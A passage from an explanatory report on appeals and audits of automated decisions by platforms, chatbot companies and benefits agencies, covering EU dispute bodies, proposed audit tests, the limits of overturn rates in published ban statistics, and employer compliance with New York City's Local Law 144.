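Some people can't reach this stage. The Centre does not accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. Someone whom a platform wrongly accuses of sharing such material, perhaps the most damaging accusation a platform can make, has to find another body or go to court. Article 21 also doesn't cover users outside the EU. In September 2026 the Canadian Press and CBC reported on Meta users in Canada who could reach only chatbots. A chatbot can make an appeal easier to start, but it doesn't help a banned user unless it can restore the account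 or pass the case to someone who can.

The workers, claimants and users above run into trouble at different points:

| | EU platform workers | South African claimants before the ruling | EU social media users |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Article 11 doesn't bar it | Barred | Allowed, though the platform may withhold its own |
| Who decides | The platform | A tribunal whose members the minister appoints | The platform, then an outside body |
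| Power to reverse | Yes | Yes | The outside body can only recommend |
| Correction for others | Required if the decision infringed a worker's rights | Came only through a lawsuit | An outside ruling settles one dispute |

South Africa's tribunal had more power than the European dispute bodies but helped appellants less, because it couldn't consider the facts that mattered. The European bodies can consider everything except what the platform refuses to send. Making their decisions binding would therefore do little for suspended users unless platforms also had to hand over the evidence.

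### Whether an appeal makes a decision seem fairer

Offering an appeal may not make people more willing to accept automated decisions, though deployers sometimes hope it will. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) describes an early test, an online experiment in which participants responded to an unwelcome moderation decision under several appeal designs. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs made the system seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made participants feel more in control. Many of the appeals they wrote went beyond the decision itself and objected to automation, inconsistent enforcement or moderation as such, and these complaints would not fit on a form that covers only whether a post broke a particular rule.

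Later results are more encouraging. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita et al., 2023) gave 267 people scenarios about loan applications. The chance to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. The study found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. This experiment and the earlier one differ in subject and design, so it's hard to say which would better predict how a suspended driver would react.

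Approval also depends on the outcome. Pan and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and varied who had supposedly made them. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries of users, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. A deployer that judges its appeals process by user satisfaction could be misled, since people who broke the rules will dislike even a fair refusal.

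### Appeals decided by software

The South African government's lawyer argued that its online system serves 15 million people a month and that staff could never replace it. Platforms can make a similar argument about 165 million complaints. According to this argument, software has to make the original decisions because there are too many for people to make, so it will have to decide the appeals as well.

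Having people review every appeal looks expensive but not impossible, because most decisions are never appealed. Reading 165 million complaints at two minutes each would take 5.5 million hours, the work of about 1,600 people full-time for two years across all the platforms in the EU. At ten minutes each, it would take about 8,100 people. In South Africa, spending ten minutes on each of a million monthly appeals would require roughly 1,200 reviewers. If each reviewer cost R150 an hour, an appeal would cost R25, compared with R370 for one month's grant. These rough figures leave out training, translation and management.

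Much of the work also doesn't need a person. Software could ask the woman about her R700, read the pharmacy receipt and approve the grant the same day.

An appeal can repeat the original mistake. If a platform flags a novelist's questions about poison and sends her complaint to the same model with the same prompt, the model will probably reach the same conclusion. An automated appeal is worth having only if it adds something, such as her explanation, the rest of the conversation, or a different model told to look for reasons the flag might be wrong.

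For serious losses, it would be sensible to let software grant appeals but leave final refusals to a person. Suppose 100,000 people appeal against account closures and software can safely restore 30,000 of the accounts within minutes. Reviewers then have 70,000 cases left to read, and can catch any that the software wrongly refused to restore. For small penalties, such as a hidden comment, software could both grant and refuse appeals, with a person checking samples of its decisions. In the EU, Article 20 would still require qualified staff to supervise.

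This division is open to abuse, because people who run scam accounts will learn what kind of appeal the software accepts and have chatbots write thousands of them. The platform would have to check a sample of the restored accounts and could send appeals from linked accounts straight to a person. The DSA already requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who often file plainly unfounded ones. A fee for every appeal would also reduce the number filed, but a fee far too small to deter a fraud ring would deter someone living on R370 a month.

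Many appeals can also be a sign that the deployer should change the original check. If 50,000 claimants appeal because the bank check counted money from relatives, deciding each case separately, by machine or by hand, is a slow way to correct one rule. The agency could group the appeals by cause, fix the rule, and reopen the cases of everyone the old rule affected, including those who never appealed. Software is good at grouping appeals by cause, and this may be its most useful role in an appeal system.

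## How to test a deployed system

An auditor has to put real or realistic cases through each of a deployer's policy, notices and appeal form to find out whether they work, because reading them is not enough. The failure marks in the table are suggestions for systems that can lead to serious penalties, such as dismissals and stopped benefits. A platform that hides comments for a day could use less strict marks, but any deployer should choose its marks before it sees its results.

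| Requirement | Test | What to measure | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, clear rules | Outsiders read the published rule and predict the decision in sampled cases | Share of penalties that most readers did not expect | More than 5% |
| Rules set in advance | The deployer replays old cases with checked outcomes on the new model | Changed verdicts, sorted by kind of conduct | The new model consistently flags something the old one allowed, and nobody announced it |
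| Individual notice | Recipients read a notice, then state the accusation and how to answer it | Share of all flagged people who received the notice and can do this | Less than 90% |
| Explanation | Volunteers get a case file containing an error, with the system's explanation | Share who find the error and name evidence that would correct it | Less than 80%, or no better than volunteers without the explanation |
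| Human review | Reviewers receive planted wrong flags among their ordinary work | Share of wrong flags they reject, and share of correct ones | They reject less than 80% of the wrong flags, or more than 10% of the correct ones |
| Appeal | Auditors file test appeals against penalties with known errors | Share reversed, time taken, and losses restored | Less than 90% reversed, or any appeal that never reaches a decider |
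| Correct penalties | Auditors re-examine a random sample of penalties | Share that were wrong, with a margin of error | The top of the margin exceeds the error rate the deployer said it would accept |

### Setting up the tests

Suppose a chatbot company wants to know whether its ban on facilitating violence gives fair warning. It could take 100 conversations that led to a penalty and 100 similar ones that did not, remove the names, and ask 20 ordinary users to read the policy and predict which conversations were penalized. The two groups should be the same size because penalties are rare in everyday traffic, so a reader who always predicted "no penalty" there would nearly always be right. If most readers expected no penalty in 12 of the 100 penalized conversations, and ten of those involved crime fiction, the company would know that its policy needs to be clearer about such stories.

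A separate group should make the same predictions without seeing the policy. If they do just as well, the text adds nothing to common sense. That is fine for a rule against theft but worrying for a specialized rule, such as one about coroners. Measuring the entropy of model judges' verdicts can't replace this test, because models can agree on a verdict that surprises users.

Notices can fail in delivery as well as in wording. If 60 percent of flagged people open a notice and 90 percent of those can state the accusation, the deployer has informed only 54 percent of the people it flagged. People can misread a letter and still say they understood it, so auditors should ask them to describe the accusation in their own words, a test that Michigan's fraud questionnaire would have failed.

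The American food stamp program already audits notices. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service reviews cases in which a state denied, terminated or suspended a household's benefits. It checks whether the decision was accurate, staff followed the procedure, the notice was clear, and the state acted on time. The national error rate was 44.5 percent in fiscal 2023, up from 23 percent in 2016. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* explains that an unclear notice makes the whole case an error even if the denial was correct, so the rate is not the share of these households that went without benefits they were entitled to. Publishing the four results separately would be more useful to anyone trying to fix the program.

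To test an explanation, an auditor could give volunteers the insurance clerk's activity log, which includes a three-hour network outage, and tell half of them that the system would not have flagged the clerk if the log had 40 fewer missing minutes. If both halves find the outage equally often, the explanation didn't help volunteers find it.

To test appeals, the auditor needs penalties that everyone agrees are wrong. A platform could let the auditor open 60 accounts, use them harmlessly, and appeal through the ordinary form after the platform bans them. The staff who decide the appeals must not know which ones are tests. If all 60 succeed, the failure rate for appeals of that kind is probably below 5 percent. The auditor should also appeal justified bans, because otherwise an office that granted every appeal would pass.

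A benefits agency needs another method, since inventing a claim can be a crime. It could ask people it already knows were wrongly penalized to appeal in the usual way, and keep paying their benefits during the test.

An auditor can test the reviewers by planting mistaken flags. Some of the mistakes should be visible in the file, such as a flag caused by an outage that the file records. Others should come to light only if the reviewer contacts the person, such as a flag on a clerk who was away at a training course. For these, the auditor needs a volunteer who will answer the phone and mention the course. The auditor cancels any resulting penalty before it takes effect.

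Results from medicine suggest that reviewers may miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Checking a message differs from checking an accusation, so people who review flags may do better or worse.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that language models used as judges had particular trouble noticing what a clinical note left out. None of the five kinds of remedy it tested, including rewording the prompt and letting the model vote several times, made detection good enough to use. A deployer that uses a model to audit its flags should therefore also test that model with deliberate omissions.

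Replaying old cases to measure churn needs no such staging, because the deployer already has the cases.

### Why overturn rates mislead

Few deployers publish results from tests like these. Some publish the number of successful appeals instead, and a low number looks like a sign of accuracy. Anthropic (2026) reports that from July to December 2025 it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. Reversals were 3.3 percent of appeals and 0.12 percent of bans.

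The error rate is the share of all bans that were wrong, and neither figure measures it. The 3.3 percent covers only people who chose to appeal. Using the 0.12 percent as the error rate would mean assuming that a ban was correct whenever the user didn't appeal or the appeal failed.

If *W* bans were wrong, a share *a* of the wrongly banned people appealed, and a share *s* of their appeals succeeded, the number of reversals is *R* = *W* × *a* × *s*. (This assumes that Anthropic reversed only wrong bans.) So

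*W* = *R* / (*a* × *s*)

If 10 percent of the wrongly banned appealed and half of them won, *W* is 1,700 / (0.10 × 0.50) = 34,000, or 2.3 percent of bans. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Wrongly banned people who appeal | Share of their appeals that succeed | Wrong bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 3,800 | 0.26% |
| 10% | 90% | 19,000 | 1.3% |
| 10% | 50% | 34,000 | 2.3% |
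| 3.6% | 50% | 94,000 | 6.5% |
| 2% | 25% | 340,000 | 23% |

Anthropic's published figures are consistent with every row. The 3.6 percent used in one row is the appeal rate for all banned accounts, so that row assumes that innocent people appeal no more often than guilty ones. Innocent people have more reason to appeal, but someone who loses a free account may open another or switch to a competitor instead.

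People often don't appeal even when a lot of money is at stake. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* found that patients appealed fewer than 1 percent of denied health insurance claims, although about a third of the appeals succeeded. The appeal rate among wrongly banned chatbot users could easily be below 10 percent.

The 3.3 percent may also include appeals that were still undecided. Anthropic's help page warns that replies are taking longer than normal. It also says that users have to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, a step that a test appeal would check.

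Bans then rose almost eightfold. In a July update, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for January to June 2026. The table also includes figures for late 2024 and early 2025, which Anthropic (2025) published in February and August 2025, respectively. For every period, the last column assumes that 10 percent of wrongly banned users appeal and that half of those who appeal win.

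| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans | Wrong bans on these assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% | 30,000 (2.7%) |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% | 20,000 (2.9%) |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% | 34,000 (2.3%) |
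| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% | 840,000 (7.4%) |

The jump to 840,000 may mean that Anthropic's systems made a larger share of mistakes in 2026. But the figures would be the same if the systems were as accurate as before and the appeals staff had become about three times as good at spotting wrong bans. Anthropic could also have found one fault and reversed thousands of bans at once.

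The overturn rate can mislead in either direction. Making the appeal form harder to find will probably lead a company to reverse fewer bans and appear more accurate, while improving its appeals will make it appear to be getting worse. The 30 percent overturn rate the European Commission reports for platforms in the EU doesn't show that they are nine times as error-prone as Anthropic was in late 2025. Outside rulings have a similar problem, because Appeals Centre Europe can judge only the suspensions for which platforms send it the material.

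It is also unclear which rules the banned users broke. Anthropic says it acts against users who break its Usage Policy, its consumer or commercial terms, or its policy on supported regions, but it gives one total for all of them. The 11.4 million could therefore include people who asked for help with a weapon and people who signed up from a country where Claude isn't available. The reports for 2024 and early 2025 mention only the Usage Policy, so the four rows may not count the same thing.

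Many of the banned accounts may not belong to individual users. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers who run networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts. Anthropic doesn't say what share of its bans involve such accounts. If half did, and the 840,000 wrong bans were all in the other half, almost 15 percent of the bans on ordinary users would be wrong. The published figures would be much more informative if Anthropic broke them down by reason for the ban, with appeals and reversals for each.

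### What a random audit adds

To learn the error rate, an auditor has to examine bans that nobody appealed. The auditor draws 300 bans at random from the complete list, investigates each one, and counts the mistakes.

If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen bans and finds no errors, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. This is because, if 1 percent of all bans were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. As a rule of thumb, the limit after *n* cases without an error is 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 cases. The total number of bans hardly affects the limit, which is about the same for 11.4 million bans as for 1.45 million. However, a 1 percent error rate across 11.4 million bans would still mean 114,000 wrongly banned accounts.

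If the auditor instead found seven wrong bans among the 300, the best estimate would be 2.3 percent, with a margin of error from roughly 1 to 5 percent. For late 2025, that would rule out the estimates of 0.26, 6.5 and 23 percent in the table of assumptions. The audit would take a few weeks of work and narrow the range far more than another 52,000 appeals would.

All this depends on the auditors recognizing mistakes. If they catch only a share *d* of the errors, the limit after a clean sample becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). Auditors who matched the upper end of the doctors' results in Biro's experiment would catch a third of the errors, so a clean sample of 300 would show only that the error rate was below about 3 percent. Planting a few known errors in the audit is a useful way to estimate *d*.

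Auditors also need to contact the people in the sample to learn what the files leave out, and some won't reply. If 60 of the 300 don't reply, the auditors should report those cases as unknown and not count them as correct.

An auditor can learn little about small groups from a general sample. If writers of crime fiction account for 1 percent of bans, a sample of 300 bans will include about three of theirs, so the auditor would need a separate sample to learn how the system treats these writers.

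Random samples are also poor at finding rare offenders whom the system missed. In the earlier example of a million benefit claimants, the detector didn't flag 985,550 people, 500 of whom were rule-breakers, and a sample of 300 of them would most likely contain no rule-breakers. Planting known violations measures misses better. When wrongful approvals are more common, sampling both approvals and denials works well. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) sets deadlines for states to finish their yearly audits of sampled unemployment claims, both paid and denied.

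In Europe, platforms already have to publish something close to an error rate. The EU's reporting template includes "accuracy indicators" for automated moderation, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the law. Its overview states that specially prompted or trained versions of Claude detect violations, but gives no error rate for them. An accuracy indicator is useful if it comes from a random audit, but one calculated from reversed appeals would have the same problem described above.

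### Who supplies the true answer

An audit compares the system's decision with the right one, and people may not agree on what that is. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten clinicians each rated the same 50 decisions by a medical AI system. Although medicine has a large body of shared knowledge, they agreed little on which mistakes mattered. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree, was 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error, 0.16 on whether the potential harm was at least moderate, and 0.04 on whether the decision was unacceptable.

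*Beyond accuracy* (2026), which is about checking AI in public services, counts an output as correct if it matches a label that people assigned. It acknowledges that the labels are judgments too and may be wrong.

Disputes about facts are the easiest to resolve. Whether the clerk attended the course, or where a user was when they opened an account, doesn't depend on how anyone reads a policy. The auditor needs better evidence, and the deployer and the flagged person can both supply some.

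If the dispute is about what the rule means, the deployer shouldn't decide alone. A company that compares its flags with its own private prompt will find very few mistakes, because the prompt produced the flags. A panel of the deployer's staff, people who live under the rule, and outsiders with no stake in it is fairer. Each member reads the facts and the policy as published on the day of the conduct, then reaches a decision independently before the group discusses the case. The staff may know what the drafters intended, but the panel should judge the conduct by what a reader could have understood from the published text.

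Suppose the panel reviews 300 penalties, finds 270 correct and six wrong, and disagrees about the other 24. The error rate is 2 percent if the disputed penalties are counted as correct and 10 percent if they are counted as wrong. The auditor should report both rates, because averaging them or letting the chair break ties would hide how much the result depends on interpretation.

The deployer can act on the 24 disputed cases without agreement. Following the approach in *General Electric*, it can lift those penalties and publish whichever reading it prefers for future cases.

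Testing more cases can't settle an objection to the rule itself, such as a clerk's view that nobody should lose a job over nine idle hours. But an auditor can report how many dismissals were based on so few idle hours, and the clerk's union could use that figure to argue its case.

### How employers followed Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, gives some idea of how deployers respond when a law requires them to notify people. It covers software that helps decide whom to hire or promote, so it concerns ranking rather than accusations. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool.

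For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching for audit reports and notices as job seekers would. They found reports from 18 of the 391 employers and notices from 13. The documents might be in a page footer, a list of careers questions or a downloadable file. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for a report, often without success. None of the reports explained enough to help a candidate decide whether to apply.

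We can't conclude that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use a hiring tool, and others may send the notice only after someone applies, which the students did not do. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It covers them only if they rely solely on the tool's output, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, so two employers could use identical software and have different obligations to candidates. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The word "primarily" in California's SB 947 may cause the same problem.

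The audits that employers published may be unusually favorable. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the usual warning level in American discrimination law. An impact ratio divides one group's success rate by that of the most successful group. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later collected all 116 public audits they could find, and found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

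The New York State Comptroller then audited the city department that enforces the law and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the audit. The comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was advised to take the complaint to the employer it concerned. The comptroller's staff also found at least 17 potential violations in bias audits from 32 companies, where the department had found one problem.

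The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It had received very few complaints, but that is weak evidence if three out of four test calls are misrouted. Timko and Schmidt report that it agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations fully and one in part. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, or to look for violations that nobody had complained about. The comptroller found that the department had the power to investigate on its own initiative but seldom used it, whereas *Null Compliance* had assumed that it lacked this power.

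A regulator could avoid much of this confusion by requiring every large employer to file a short statement saying whether it uses a covered tool and explaining its answer. A missing statement would then be evidence of noncompliance.

### Who can run the tests

The deployer can run all seven tests most easily because it already has the cases, the model and the reviewers. But it has an incentive to choose easy cases and publish only good results, as some New York employers may have done. An outside auditor should therefore draw the samples and plant the errors, and the deployer should agree in advance to publish whatever the auditor finds.

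Someone running the full set of tests would need:

- a complete list of penalties, including those the deployer later reversed;
- the file and notice for each sampled case, with the policy text, prompt, threshold and model version in use that day;
- a way to run the old and new versions of the system on chosen cases;
- permission to contact the people in the sample, and to place test cases among the ordinary reviews and appeals.

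None of this requires the model's source code, so a vendor's trade secrets need not block the audit as they did in Houston. But the deployer has to secure the access these tests need in its contract with the vendor before it buys the system. Lawmakers could help by specifying what auditors may see. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules under Local Law 144 left auditors, or bodies that set standards for them, to work out how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

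Auditors can't sample decisions from a system they don't know about, and even a complete list of systems can be hard to get. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City relies on its agencies to say which AI tools they use.

Regulators are best placed to demand access, and they can compare deployers. Unions, claimants' groups and journalists usually can't do either, but they can still test the notices people receive. A drivers' association could collect 50 suspension notices from its members, remove the names, and ask other drivers what they think each suspended driver was accused of. It could also publish the cases in which most drivers would have predicted no penalty. This can show that a notice is unintelligible, but not how often the company suspends people wrongly, because the members volunteered their cases.

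Auditing private conversations can itself intrude on users' privacy. A crime novelist, for example, may not want strangers reading her chats to decide whether a model misjudged them. Auditors could ask for consent where possible, work on the company's premises, and see only what the dispute requires. People who refuse consent may differ from those who agree, which would make the sample less reliable, so the auditor should report how many refused.

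A random audit costs little compared with the penalties at stake. If three people each spend half an hour on every case in a sample of 300, at $40 an hour, the audit costs $18,000 plus the time to contact people. A large agency could afford one every quarter and another after each change of model.

*Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who may scrutinize it and what result triggers action. It notes that a public body may both justify and scrutinize its own system, which is a good reason to have someone else do the scrutiny. The trigger should be specific enough that nobody can dispute afterward whether it was met. For example, a benefits agency might commit to suspending automatic penalties if more than six in a quarterly sample of 300 are wrong, and to reopening every case with the same fault.
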